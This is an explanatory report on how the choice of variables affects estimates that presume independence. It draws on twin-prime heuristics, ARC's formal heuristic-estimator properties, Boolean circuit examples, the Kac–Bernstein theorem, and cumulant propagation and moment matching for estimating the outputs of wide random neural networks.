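# How the Choice of Variables Shapes Estimates That Presume Independence

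## How presuming independence works, and where the choice of variables enters

Two quantities X and Y are independent when the value of one carries no information about the value of the other. The average of their product then equals the product of their averages: E[XY] = E[X]·E[Y], where E means the average, or expected value. When we know E[X] and E[Y] but not how X and Y are related, we can presume independence and use E[X]·E[Y] as an estimate of E[XY]. We keep this estimate until we find a relation between them. Number theorists use this method to estimate how often patterns of primes occur, and physicists do much the same when they treat the velocities of separate gas molecules as unrelated.

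The rule doesn't specify which variables to use as X and Y, and most problems allow more than one choice. Two people can therefore apply the rule correctly and get different estimates of the same quantity. This matters most in attempts to apply the rule mechanically to large computations, such as logical circuits and neural networks, where no mathematician is choosing sensible variables for each case.

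### Estimates about prime numbers

The usual illustration is the twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. It opens *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022), a paper from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organisation. By the prime number theorem, a random whole number x between 1 and N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm, and so is x+2. The probability that both are prime is very hard to calculate, but presuming independence gives a guess of 1/ln N times 1/ln N. That makes about N/(ln N)² twin prime pairs up to N, or roughly 5,200 below a million, and the number grows without limit as N grows. Treating different pairs as independent of each other as well gives probability 1 to the twin prime conjecture, that there are infinitely many such pairs.

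Christiano and colleagues credit the rule to a 2012 blog post by the mathematician Terence Tao. His "basic heuristic" is that events with "no obvious reason to be strongly correlated" should behave as if they were jointly independent. For events with one known link, he gave a more advanced version that presumes independence only after accounting for that link.

If x+2 is replaced with x+1, the same calculation predicts N/(ln N)² pairs of neighbouring primes and again gives probability 1 to there being infinitely many. But there is exactly one such pair, 2 and 3, because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even. Christiano and colleagues use the example to separate two sources of error. The first is chance, which the probabilities in the estimate cover. For example, a stretch of a hundred numbers in which the rule predicts one twin prime pair may well contain none. The second, which those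 probabilities don't cover, is that somebody may notice a relation between X and Y that nobody had taken into account. They call an estimate that can be overturned in this way defeasible.

Evenness also shifts the estimate for twin primes, as does divisibility by other primes, and the correction for each prime p can be calculated separately. If x and x+2 were independent, the probability that neither is a multiple of p would be (1 − 1/p)². For p = 2 that is 1/4, but x and x+2 are always odd together, so the true probability is 1/2 and the estimate should double. For p = 3 independence gives 4/9, but the true probability is 1/3, so the estimate should shrink by a quarter. For p = 5 it should shrink by a further sixteenth. The product of these factors over all primes is about 1.32, which is the increase of "about 30%" that Christiano and colleagues report for all known corrections together.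 For x and x+1, the factor for p = 2 is zero, so the whole estimate is zero.

Other relations are much harder to find. Fermat's last theorem implies that no positive whole numbers satisfy a³ + b³ = c³. Christiano and colleagues show that repeatedly presuming independence instead predicts about one solution with a and b up to 100, two up to 10,000, and a total that grows without limit. This estimate is wrong because it treats different values of a as separate chances. An algebraic identity converts any solution into a larger one, and every large solution arises from a smaller one in this way, so if there are no small solutions, there are none at all. Taking this into account lowers the estimated probability of a solution from 1 to 0.

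In all of these cases the variables stayed fixed and somebody added a fact about how they relate. One can also keep the facts and change the variables. An example from *steelmanning heuristic arguments*, an essay by a former critic of ARC's programme, shows how. Presuming independence gives 1/4 × 1/6 = 1/24 as the fraction of whole numbers that are multiples of both 4 and 6, and the true fraction is 1/12. The essay corrects the estimate by considering only even numbers, among which the two properties are independent. But a number is a multiple of 4 and 6 exactly when it is a multiple of 4 and 3, so presuming independence for 4 and 3 gives the right answer, 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/12, without that correction.

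### What a heuristic estimator should do

Christiano and colleagues want to formalize this kind of reasoning, as formal logic did for proof. A proof checker is a program that takes a statement and a proposed proof and returns "true", "false" or "don't know". A heuristic estimator, in their definition, is an efficient program that takes a mathematical expression and a set of arguments and always returns a number, its best guess at the expression's value. With no arguments, it returns a default. It accepts a set of arguments because no single one is conclusive. If Alice has a reason to think a quantity is large and Bob has a reason to think it is small, the program has to weigh both.

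They ask for six properties:

- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- Estimates add up. The estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y.
- Proofs count. If there is a proof that X is never negative, then some corresponding argument keeps the estimate of X from being negative, whatever other arguments come with it.
- An argument with no bearing on X leaves the estimate of X where it was.
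- Repeating the arguments or changing their order makes no difference.
- If no argument gives a reason to think that X and Y are related, the estimate of XY is the estimate of X times the estimate of Y.

These properties are hard to meet, though they sound mild. Take an estimator that accepts proofs of upper and lower bounds and returns the midpoint of the best bounds so far. Let A and B be two quantities, each 0 or 1, with definitions so complicated that nobody can prove anything more about them. The best bounds on the product AB are then 0 and 1, so the estimator returns 1/2, where a sensible guess would be 1/4. It also returns 1/2 for each of A(1−B), (1−A)B and (1−A)(1−B). The four estimates sum to 2 although the products always sum to 1, so the estimator lacks the second property. Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six.

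They deliberately do not require each new argument to bring the estimate closer to the truth. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1 and the default estimate of A+B+C is 0. A proof that A = 1 moves the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so a valid argument has made the estimate worse.

The fourth and sixth properties are informal, and both depend on an undefined idea of when things are related. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, ARC suggests that two facts are uncorrelated in the relevant sense if a smart gambler with limited computing power would bet on them as if they were. The trillionth digit of π and the next election are a clear example, but ARC acknowledges that reasonable people can disagree about harder ones. The hope behind ARC's programme is that whenever a simple heuristic argument fails, a better argument exists that explains the failure.

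The second and third properties matter most for the choice of variables. Together they imply that if X and Y are provably equal, some argument makes their estimates equal. So an estimator may at first give 1/24 for "a multiple of 4 and 6" and 1/12 for "a multiple of 4 and 3", but once it has the proof that these are the same event, it must give them the same number. The requirement doesn't determine which number, though in this case a little more proof would. For a computation with millions of steps, nobody can expect to have such a proof, and two descriptions may each give a default estimate, with no obvious way to rank them.

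### Circuits and neural networks

Christiano and colleagues propose studying the problem in Boolean circuits. A Boolean circuit takes inputs z₁, z₂, ..., each 0 or 1, and passes them through a fixed sequence of gates. Each gate takes two earlier values and returns a new one. AND returns 1 if both are 1, OR if at least one is, and XOR if exactly one is. The task is to estimate how often the final gate returns 1 when every input is a fair coin flip. Running the circuit on random inputs and counting the results fails for rare outcomes. Telling a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹² would take about 2²⁵⁶ runs, while reasoning from the circuit's structure can sometimes distinguish them quickly.

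A neural network is a circuit of a different kind, with real numbers in place of bits. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, define the plainest sort, the multilayer perceptron, as matrices alternating with simple functions:

M(x) = W⁽ᴸ⁺¹⁾ φ_L( W⁽ᴸ⁾ … φ₂( W⁽²⁾ φ₁( W⁽¹⁾ x ) ) … )

The input x is a list of n numbers. The first matrix W⁽¹⁾ turns it into n new numbers, each a weighted sum of the old ones. The activation function φ₁ then acts on each of those numbers separately, and the process repeats through L hidden layers until a last matrix produces the output. The entries of the matrices are the network's weights, which are the same for every input. The numbers computed along the way are its activations, which depend on the input. Wu and colleagues hold the weights fixed and estimate the average output over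 random inputs without running any of those inputs through the network. Their default activation function is the rectified linear unit, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. For random networks of width 256 with four hidden layers, their methods beat sampling by a factor of more than 100 at some computing budgets.

The activations in one layer form a vector a with n coordinates. A basis is a choice of directions along which to measure this vector. In the neuron basis, each coordinate is the activation of one neuron. Any rotation Q turns a into a new list Qa that holds the same information. If we also replace the next matrix W with WQᵀ, where Qᵀ is the reverse rotation, the output stays the same for every input, because (WQᵀ)(Qa) = Wa. But assuming that the neurons are independent is different from assuming that the rotated coordinates are independent, and the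 two assumptions can lead to different estimates.

### One Boolean function written four ways

The simplest estimator for a circuit presumes that the two values entering each gate are independent. It gives each circuit input probability 1/2 of being 1, then works through the gates in order. If the values entering a gate have probabilities p and q of being 1, the estimator assigns its output probability pq for AND, 1 − (1−p)(1−q) for OR, and p(1−q) + q(1−p) for XOR. The estimate is the probability assigned to the last gate's output.

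Christiano and colleagues presume independence to estimate the probability that a circuit with three inputs outputs 1. The circuit's last gate is an XOR of two AND gates. They estimate a probability of 3/8 for each AND gate, so their estimate for the output is (3/8)(5/8) + (5/8)(3/8) = 30/64, or about 47%. The true probability is 2/8, because only (1,0,0) and (0,0,1) produce a 1 out of the eight possible inputs (z₁, z₂, z₃).

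One wiring that gives these numbers feeds z₁ OR z₂ into one AND gate and z₂ OR z₃ into another, with z₁ XOR z₃ as the second input to both. The estimates are correct through the two AND gates, each of which returns 1 for three of the eight possible inputs. The error arises at the final XOR, because the AND gates share an input and so tend to agree. Both are 1 for a quarter of the inputs, whereas independence would make it 9/64, or 14%. An XOR returns 0 when its inputs agree, so the estimate is too high.

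The following rewriting is this report's own and does not appear in the paper. The circuit returns 1 exactly when z₂ is 0 and z₁ differs from z₃, so it computes the same function as (z₁ XOR z₃) AND NOT z₂. The same estimator, applied to this formula, gives 1/2 for the XOR, 1/2 for NOT z₂, and 1/4 for the AND, which is the correct value. The estimate is exact because each input appears only once in the formula, so two values that meet at a gate share no ancestor and are independent.

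Other ways of writing the function give still other estimates. One can list the two successful inputs and join them with an OR. Each input has probability 1/8, so the rule for OR gives 1 − (7/8)² = 15/64. Since the two inputs can never occur together, joining them with an XOR gives the same function, but the estimate becomes 14/64.

| How the function is written | Estimate with all gates presumed independent |
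|---|---|
| XOR of two AND gates that share an input | 30/64 |
| (z₁ XOR z₃) AND NOT z₂ | 16/64 (the true value) |
| The two successful inputs, joined by OR | 15/64 |
| The two successful inputs, joined by XOR | 14/64 |

Simplifying the circuit first is easy with three inputs, because anyone can write out all eight rows of its truth table. But they can then count the 1s directly and don't need an estimate. With 256 inputs, there are too many rows to list, and a simpler form, if one exists, may be as hard to find as the answer.

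### Rotating the coordinates

The second case has no gates in it. Let X and Y be independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and let both have the same fourth moment m, which is the average of X⁴. The fourth moment measures how much of a variable's spread comes from rare large values. Now turn the axes by 45 degrees and describe the same pair of numbers by

u = (X + Y)/√2 and v = (X − Y)/√2.

The new coordinates also have mean 0 and variance 1, and they are uncorrelated because their product, uv = (X² − Y²)/2, averages to zero. So far, someone working with u and v has no reason to suspect that they are related.

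Suppose we want the average of u²v². If we presume that u and v are independent, we multiply the average of u² by the average of v² and get 1. We can instead start from X and Y, which really are independent. Squaring the expression for uv gives u²v² = (X⁴ − 2X²Y² + Y⁴)/4, whose average is (m − 2 + m)/4 = (m − 1)/2.

| Distribution of X and Y | Fourth moment m | True average of u²v² | Estimate if u and v are presumed independent |
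|---|---|---|---|
| Random signs, +1 or −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Gaussian (the bell curve) | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Laplace (a sharper peak and heavier tails) | 6 | 2.5 | 1 |

When X and Y are random signs, v is zero if they are equal and u is zero if they are opposite, so u²v² is always 0 and the estimate of 1 is too high. With the Laplace distribution, the estimate is too low because a rare large value of X tends to make both u² and v² large. This error can be arbitrarily large. For example, a variable that is zero 99% of the time and ±10 otherwise has variance 1 and fourth moment 100, so the true average of u²v² is 49.5, while the estimate is still 1.

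X and Y are not better variables than u and v in general, since the same formulas express X and Y in terms of u and v: X = (u + v)/√2 and Y = (u − v)/√2. If u and v had been the independent pair, presuming independence for X and Y would have been the same mistake. Someone who has only the means, variances and correlations cannot tell which pair is independent, because those numbers are the same for both pairs.

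The two answers agree only in the Gaussian row, and an old theorem explains why. Sergei Bernstein and Mark Kac each proved that if X and Y are independent, and X + Y and X − Y are also independent, then X and Y must be Gaussian. *Rigid characterizations of probability measures through independence, with applications* (2024) states this result for vectors as well as single numbers. It also uses the result to derive the physicist James Clerk Maxwell's older theorem that the only distributions that look the same from every angle and have independent coordinates are Gaussians centred on zero with equal spread in all directions.

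Georges Darmois and Vladimir Skitovich separately extended the result in 1953 to any number of variables and almost any pair of weighted sums. *An Information-Theoretic Proof of the Kac–Bernstein Theorem* (2022) states the theorem for two or more independent variables X₁ to Xₙ with finite variances. If two weighted sums of these variables, with no coefficient equal to zero, are independent of each other, then every one of the variables is Gaussian. The version in *On Heyde's theorem for locally compact Abelian groups* (2020) adds that a variable may instead be degenerate, that is, a constant. The theorem would fail without the condition on the coefficients, because X₁ and X₂ are themselves weighted sums, with zeros for all the other coefficients, and they are independent whatever their distributions.

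If two variables are independent, rotating them by any angle other than a multiple of 90 degrees makes them dependent unless both are Gaussian. Similarly, if the activations of a layer of n neurons were independent and not Gaussian, any two rotated coordinates that each mix all of the neurons would depend on each other. So outside the Gaussian case, presuming independence can't be right in both the neuron basis and such a rotated basis.

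The theorems are about full independence, so a single average can still come out right by luck when the variables are dependent. Let X and Y each be 0 with probability 2/3 and ±√3 with probability 1/6 each. The variance is 1 and the fourth moment is 3, as for a Gaussian, so the presumed value of 1 for the average of u²v² is correct. But u and v are not independent. Each equals √6 with probability 1/36, but they never both do, because u equals √6 only when X and Y are equal, which makes v zero. An estimate that depended on how often both equal √6 would be wrong. So agreement between two bases on one quantity is weak evidence that either is a good choice.

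### Events as variables, and five ways to choose

Variables can be events that span many parts of a computation, as well as single gates or coordinates. ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* gives an example from a grid simulation in which each cell is alive or dead and changes according to its neighbours. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that travels diagonally across empty space. Imagine two sensors on a diagonal, 25 cells apart, each of which fires on 0.1% of time steps. If they were independent, the second would fire 100 steps after the first on 0.0001% of steps. In the example, this happens on 0.01% of steps. Treating every cell as independent implies no link between the sensors, so it leaves the excess unexplained. ARC then introduces a new event, in which the five cells of a glider happen to be present at the start. This has a probability of about 0.004% per cell, and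 a glider on the right diagonal sets off both sensors 100 steps apart, so the estimated rate rises to about 0.004%. This estimate is still crude, because it ignores gliders that form later and underestimates the debris in their way, but it is forty times the rate from coincidence alone. Gliders are not part of the simulation's rules, so someone had to think of them before they could be used in the estimate.

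There are five main views on where the variables should come from. The simplest is to take them from the computation as it stands, gate by gate or neuron by neuron. The second is to adopt a general rule, such as choosing the distribution with the greatest entropy that fits the known facts, or requiring that the estimate stay the same when the coordinates rotate. The third is to measure the activations on real inputs and choose coordinates that fit the measurements, for instance ones in which the activations are uncorrelated. The fourth is to treat the weights as random and ask what a typical network of that shape would do. The fifth is to have no fixed choice and use the variables defined in each argument given to the estimator.

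## Using the computation's own gates and neurons

The simplest choice is to use the variables the computation already has, which are the gates of a circuit or the neurons of a network. This avoids a search and keeps anyone from picking variables to favour an answer. Each gate's rule also involves only its inputs, so an estimator that works with those values can handle a huge computation in small steps, each with a short formula.

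The default estimate will often be wrong, as it was for the circuit with a shared input. But an estimator can correct it by recording how the variables are related, without changing which variables it uses. If a circuit only adds and multiplies, and its inputs are independent Gaussians, recording enough relations always gives the exact average. For these circuits, a poor choice of variables still allows an exact answer, but the estimator has to record more relations to reach it, sometimes so many that the calculation is impractical. Christiano and colleagues describe a series of methods that record more and more relations.

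### From means to covariances

In an arithmetic circuit, each gate adds or multiplies two real numbers. The inputs here are independent standard normal variables (mean 0, variance 1). Mean propagation is the gate-by-gate method used earlier for Boolean circuits, with means in place of probabilities. Each input gets a mean of 0, and each constant gets its own value. An addition gate gets the sum of its two incoming means, and a multiplication gate gets their product.

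The addition rule is exact, because averages add whether or not the quantities are related. Only the multiplication rule presumes independence. The simplest example of its failure is z², which a circuit computes by sending an input z into both sides of a multiplication gate. The two values entering the gate are the same number, so they are completely dependent. Mean propagation estimates the average of z² as 0 × 0 = 0, but the true average is 1, because z has mean 0 and variance 1.

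Covariance propagation also keeps a variance for each value and a covariance for each pair. Write μ for a mean and σ for a covariance, with σ_XX for the variance of X. The covariance is the amount by which the average of a product differs from the product of the averages, so a multiplication gate now has an exact rule:

E[XY] = μ_X μ_Y + σ_XY

For z² this correctly gives 0 + 1 = 1. Covariance propagation also handles gates with a shared ancestor. In (z₁ + z₂)(1 + z₂), the factors have means 0 and 1, so mean propagation estimates 0. Both factors contain z₂, so their covariance is 1, and covariance propagation returns the correct average of 1.

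The difficulty moves one step further on. Later gates will need the covariance of XY with some other value V, and that depends on how X, Y and V vary together as a trio, which nobody has recorded. Covariance propagation treats the three as jointly Gaussian, which gives

Cov(XY, V) = μ_X σ_YV + μ_Y σ_XV

Var(XY) = σ_XY² + 2σ_XY μ_X μ_Y + σ_XX σ_YY + σ_XX μ_Y² + σ_YY μ_X²

For z², the rules correctly give a mean of 1 and a variance of 2. For z⁴, whose true mean is 3, the estimate depends on the gates. If the circuit multiplies z² by z², the estimated mean is 1 × 1 + 2 = 3. If it multiplies z³ by z, the rules give those two values means of 0 and a covariance of 1, so the estimated mean is 1. Even when the estimate for z⁴ is right, the estimate for z⁶ is wrong if the circuit multiplies z⁴ by z². The estimated covariance of those two values is 1 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 4, so the estimated mean is 3 × 1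 + 4 = 7, while the true mean is 15.

### The partition formula and cumulant propagation

Cumulants extend the same idea from pairs to larger groups. To write the average of a product in terms of cumulants κ, list every way of splitting the variables into groups, multiply the cumulants of the groups within each splitting, and add up the results:

E[X₁X₂⋯X_k] = Σ_π ∏_{S in π} κ(X_s : s in S)

Here π runs over the partitions of {1, ..., k} and S over the groups in π. For one variable the formula gives κ(X) = E[X], and for two it makes κ(X, Y) the covariance. For three variables there are five splittings:

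E[XYZ] = κ(X)κ(Y)κ(Z) + κ(X,Y)κ(Z) + κ(X,Z)κ(Y) + κ(Y,Z)κ(X) + κ(X,Y,Z)

The last term is the part of the total that the means and covariances don't account for. If X, Y and Z all equal z², the first four terms sum to 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 7 and the total is 15, so the third cumulant of z² is 8. Covariance propagation left out this 8 when it multiplied z⁴ by z².

Cumulant propagation carries all cumulants up to some order K through the circuit. For a multiplication gate, the partition formula gives rules such as

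κ(XY, V) = κ(X, Y, V) + κ(X)κ(Y, V) + κ(Y)κ(X, V)

When a rule needs a cumulant that the estimator doesn't track, the estimator uses zero. Setting κ(X, Y, V) to zero turns this rule into the earlier covariance rule. Zero is a natural default because any cumulant that mixes two independent groups of variables is zero. A Gaussian's cumulants above the second order are also zero, so treating variables as jointly Gaussian is the same as setting their higher cumulants to zero. Christiano and colleagues therefore regard this default as a broader presumption of independence, which assumes that n variables don't interact until someone points out an interaction.

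An estimator can take a list of which cumulants to track instead of tracking every one of a given order, which can reduce an exponential amount of work to a manageable amount. Christiano and colleagues count such a list as an argument in their sense. They did not think zero was always the right guess for the untracked cumulants, partly because that guess can give a negative estimate for the average of a square.

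### Where a basis matters

Each layer of a neural network presents a choice between describing its values by neurons or by rotated coordinates. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* splits cumulant propagation into alternating deduction and projection steps. A deduction step performs one operation of the computation exactly, and a projection step then simplifies the result to keep it from growing too large. An exact step gives the same answer in any coordinates, so the choice of basis can affect the estimate only through what the projection step discards.

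Multiplication by a weight matrix W needs no simplification. If Z = WX, each cumulant of Z is a weighted sum of cumulants of X of the same order. For the third order,

κ(Z_i, Z_j, Z_k) = Σ_{a,b,c} W_ia W_jb W_kc κ(X_a, X_b, X_c)

The cumulants of each order form a tensor: a list of means, a square of covariances, a cube of third-order cumulants and so on. After a rotation, each entry of the new cube is a weighted sum of entries of the old one, so a cube of zeros stays all zeros. Because the rotation can be reversed, a cube with a nonzero entry can't become all zeros. Whether all third-order cumulants are zero therefore doesn't depend on the basis, and an estimator that discards whole orders makes the same assumption whichever coordinates it uses.

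The effect of discarding entries from a covariance matrix depends on the choice of variables. Suppose two activations x and y have variances 1 and 4 and covariance 0. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives u = (x + y)/√2 and v = (x − y)/√2, which each have variance (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5 and have covariance (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5. Someone who presumes that u and v are uncorrelated replaces −1.5 with 0. After rotating back, x and y both have variance 2.5, instead of 1 and 4.

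The error then affects the estimated output of the next activation function. If x is Gaussian with mean 0, the average of the rectified linear unit (ReLU) applied to x is about 0.4 times the standard deviation of x. This average is 0.40 with the true variance and 0.63 with the wrong one.

An estimate that is the same in every basis can still be wrong. When X and Y were random signs, the true average of u²v² was 0. Setting every cumulant above the second order to zero gives 1 in both the original and the rotated basis. The error comes from dropping a fourth-order cumulant, κ(u, u, v, v), which equals −1.

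Activation functions single out a basis because they act on each neuron separately. Take two neurons with values 1 and −1. The ReLU turns them into 1 and 0. In the rotated coordinates, the pair becomes u = 0 and v = √2. Applying the ReLU there changes nothing, so rotating back gives 1 and −1 again. An estimator therefore has to apply the function in the neuron basis, whatever coordinates it used to store the layer. This is the best technical argument for using neurons as variables. The average of φ(x), for an activation function φ and one neuron x, depends only on the distribution of x, whereas in a rotated basis it depends on the joint distribution of many coordinates.

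### Cumulant propagation in wide random networks

Wu and colleagues ran the most thorough test of this approach so far. They draw each weight of a network of width n independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2/n, and the inputs are n independent standard normal variables. They apply the estimator to one network at a time and average its squared error over many random networks. They compare it with Monte Carlo sampling, which averages the network's outputs over N random inputs and has a squared error proportional to 1/N.

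The method starts with a covariance matrix equal to the identity and all other cumulants zero, and then updates the cumulants up to order K at every layer. It has a chance of working because the number entering each activation function is a weighted sum of n activations. By the central limit theorem, a sum of many terms with unrelated random weights is close to Gaussian, whatever the terms look like. The higher cumulants should therefore be small in a wide network, and Wu and colleagues prove bounds on how small:

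| Cumulant of the values entering an activation function | Typical size at width n, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| Variance of one neuron | 1 |
| Covariance of two different neurons | 1/√n |
| Third-order cumulant | 1/n |
| Fourth-order cumulant in which each neuron appears an even number of times | 1/n |
| Any other fourth-order cumulant | 1/n^(3/2) |

To pass cumulants through an activation function φ, they write it as a sum of Hermite polynomials. These are 1, x, x² − 1, x³ − 3x and so on, and any two of them are uncorrelated when x is a standard normal. If a neuron's input z has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expansion is

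φ(z) = Σ_k (1/k!) c_k σᵏ He_k((z − μ)/σ)

where He_k is the k-th Hermite polynomial and c_k is the average of the k-th derivative of φ over a Gaussian with that mean and variance. An ordinary power series wouldn't do. Means and variances do not shrink as the network widens, so infinitely many terms of a power series stay equally important, and cutting it off anywhere leaves an error that no amount of width removes. The Hermite coefficients gather those terms together in advance.

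For two jointly Gaussian inputs Z_i and Z_j, the expansion gives

Cov(φ(Z_i), φ(Z_j)) = Σ_{k≥1} (1/k!) c_k(i) c_k(j) Cov(Z_i, Z_j)ᵏ

where c_k(i) is the coefficient for neuron i. Take ReLUs with standard normal inputs, for which c₁ is 1/2 and c₂ is about 0.40. At width 256, the covariance of two different neurons is around 1/16. The first term of the sum is then 0.0156 and the second is 0.0003, so keeping only the first costs about 2%, and less in wider networks.

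But if i and j are the same neuron, the covariance is the variance, which is 1, so its powers never shrink. At any width, the first term gives an output variance of 0.25, about a quarter below the true value of 0.341. This problem of repeated neuron indices affects every cumulant in which one neuron appears more than once.

Wu and colleagues solve it with what they call power cumulants. They replace repeated appearances of a neuron with a single appearance of a power of its output. The variance becomes E[φ(Z_i)²] − E[φ(Z_i)]², and both averages involve only one Gaussian variable, so the estimator can calculate them exactly. For the ReLU they give 0.5 − 0.159 = 0.341. Third-order cumulants work in the same way:

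κ(φ_i, φ_i, φ_j) = κ(φ_i², φ_j) − 2κ(φ_i)κ(φ_i, φ_j)

where φ_i is short for φ(Z_i). Every cumulant on the right involves different neurons, so its series can stop early. "The same neuron twice" has no meaning in rotated coordinates, and this is the point at which the algorithm depends on the neuron basis.

### The trace correction

A second adjustment, used when K is odd, keeps one number from the cumulants of order K + 1. The aim is a squared error of order 1/nᴷ. For K = 3, most fourth-order cumulants have squares of order 1/n³, so the estimator can ignore them. But those in which each neuron appears an even number of times have squares of order 1/n², which is too large to ignore. Tracking all of them would take a lot of computation, so the algorithm keeps only the trace, which is the sum of κ(X_i, X_i, X_j, X_j) over all i and j.

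The case K = 1 shows why one number can be enough. The trace is the sum of the variances, and the algorithm treats every neuron in a layer as having the average variance and every pair as uncorrelated. For the covariance matrix diag(1, 4), it uses 2.5 for both variances, the same values that the rotation above gave. This is badly wrong if the next layer depends only on x. But a row of random Gaussian weights is equally likely to point in any direction, and the variance of the weighted sum it produces, averaged over directions, is exactly 2.5 times the row's squared length. In a wide network, the deviations from this average largely cancel. Wu and colleagues explain more generally that rotation leaves the distribution of the weights unchanged, so it makes sense to split each tensor into parts that rotations do not mix, of which the trace is the simplest.

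With this correction, their version of mean propagation tracks variances as well as means, while the 2022 version tracks only means. For the activation function φ(z) = z² and a standard normal input, their version returns the correct average of 1 because it averages φ over a Gaussian with the tracked variance.

They note that keeping each neuron's own variance would be more accurate than keeping the average, which is a small piece of evidence for using neurons as the variables. After a random rotation of a wide layer, all the coordinates have nearly the same variance, so recording the variances separately would add almost nothing. In the neuron basis, the variances differ enough to be worth recording separately.

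### Theorems and experiments

Wu and colleagues prove two theorems for networks with a fixed number of layers, growing width n, and polynomial activation functions. By Theorem 5.1, the basic algorithm reaches a squared error of order ε² in time of order n²/ε², the same order as sampling. The target ε can shrink as the network widens, though no faster than some power of 1/n, and a smaller target requires a larger K. Theorem 5.2 applies when ε² is of order 1/n² or smaller. In that case, storing the tensors more compactly cuts the time to order n/ε² without changing the estimate, which makes the algorithm faster than sampling by a factor of n.

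The experiments used ReLU networks, which the proofs don't cover, with widths from 4 to 256, 2 to 12 hidden layers, and K from 1 to 4. To get the true averages, the team ran about 17 billion random inputs through each network. At width 256 with four hidden layers, the best versions beat sampling across seven orders of magnitude of compute, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. With two hidden layers, the advantage was a factor of around 1,000. Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spaces its inputs more evenly than random sampling does, improved on plain sampling by a factor of 1 to 10. Two other activation functions, GELU (a smooth relative of the ReLU) and tanh, gave similar results.

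Depth is the method's main weakness. With eight hidden layers, it did worse than sampling once K reached 4. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ for L hidden layers, and their measurements roughly fit this. The error of sampling does not grow with depth. In narrow networks, raising K can even make the estimate worse. These comparisons count arithmetic operations; when running time was measured instead, the method's advantage was generally smaller or absent, which the team attributes to unoptimised code.

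The ablation in section 6.4 of the paper removes both adjustments, the power cumulants and the trace. The full algorithm's squared error falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ as the width grows. Without the adjustments, the error levels off and the method can no longer compete with sampling. For K = 2, the ablated version makes the mistake described above for the ReLU, using 0.25 where the variance is 0.341. Both versions use neurons as variables and track cumulants up to the same order, so the estimate's accuracy also depends on which information about those variables the estimator keeps.

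Cumulant propagation has a larger advantage for rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last activation function with a threshold that returns 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the average output is a probability. They ran the K = 3 version with about as much compute as 5,695 samples require. With that much compute, sampling is worse than guessing zero for any probability below about 1 in 5,700. Cumulant propagation had a relative error under 30% for probabilities a hundred times smaller than that, and it beat every alternative until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1 in 5,700. For even smaller probabilities, no method did much better than guessing zero.

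Two of the alternatives help explain the result. The first estimated the mean and variance of the threshold's input from samples and assumed the input was Gaussian. It did about as well as cumulant propagation with only a mean and variance, so most of its error came from ignoring the third and higher cumulants. The second also estimated the third cumulant from samples. It did better, but not as well as calculating that cumulant from the weights. An assumption that barely affects an estimate of the average can therefore cause large errors in the tail of the same distribution.

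### Exact moment matching

In *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks*, Kuang and Lin (2026) stop at the second order but calculate the mean and covariance more precisely. After each layer, moment matching replaces the true distribution with a Gaussian that has the same mean and covariance. Kuang and Lin derive exact formulas for these when the layer's input is Gaussian, for five activation functions including the ReLU and GELU. The formulas also cover residual layers, which add a linear function of their input to their output.

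For pairs of different neurons, Wu and colleagues keep only the first term of the Hermite series. They argue that exact covariances would hardly change their results, because in a wide random network the difference shrinks faster than the rest of the error. That fits the 2% figure above. The argument would not hold for two neurons with identical weights. Their covariance equals their variance, which is 0.341 for a ReLU with a standard normal input, but the one-term rule gives 0.25.

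Kuang and Lin use copied neurons to show that ignoring covariances can make the estimated variance too small. Their example network copies a standard normal input X into m hidden neurons and outputs the average of the copies. The output is just X, with variance 1. Presuming the neurons independent gives an estimated variance of 1/m, which goes to zero as the layer widens. Covariance propagation is exact for this network. Kuang and Lin also found estimated spreads that were too small in tests that included a wide network with trained weights.

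They also build a network for which moment matching fails. A hidden value equals 2 if the input is positive and 0 if it is negative, so it has mean 1 and variance 1. The output is a weight α if the hidden value exceeds 3, and 0 otherwise. Since the hidden value never exceeds 2, the output is always 0. But moment matching treats the hidden value as a Gaussian with mean 1 and variance 1, which exceeds 3 about 2.3% of the time. It therefore estimates the average output as about 0.023α, and this error grows without limit as α increases. The error comes entirely from the shape of one variable's distribution, not from relations between neurons, because each layer has only one neuron.

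Kuang and Lin tested their formulas on 36 kinds of random network, each at three levels of input variance. They compared each method's Gaussian with the one that has the true mean and covariance, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. At the highest input variance, the median divergence for linearisation, which replaces the network with a straight-line approximation, was about 340 times that of moment matching.

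Kuang and Lin prove that for smooth activation functions, the error of moment matching shrinks with the fourth power of the input's spread, while the error of linearisation shrinks with the second power. The result doesn't require random weights or a wide network, but it only helps when the inputs vary little. Wu and colleagues' theorems allow inputs that vary widely, but rely on the network being wide and its weights being random. Kuang and Lin's formulas also leave out softmax, and therefore the attention layers in today's language models.

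### What changes when a network is trained

One objection is that wide random networks are the easy case. The central limit argument needs weights that are independent of the activations they multiply, but training fits the weights to the activations. The trace correction also depends on randomness. Averaging the variances of x and y does little harm if the next layer's weights point in a random direction, but a trained layer may well use only x.

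The method starts from a Gaussian approximation and tracks the lowest-order departures from it. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, a companion post to the paper, acknowledges that specific higher-order departures can become much more important in a trained network, and that the algorithm would have to track those.

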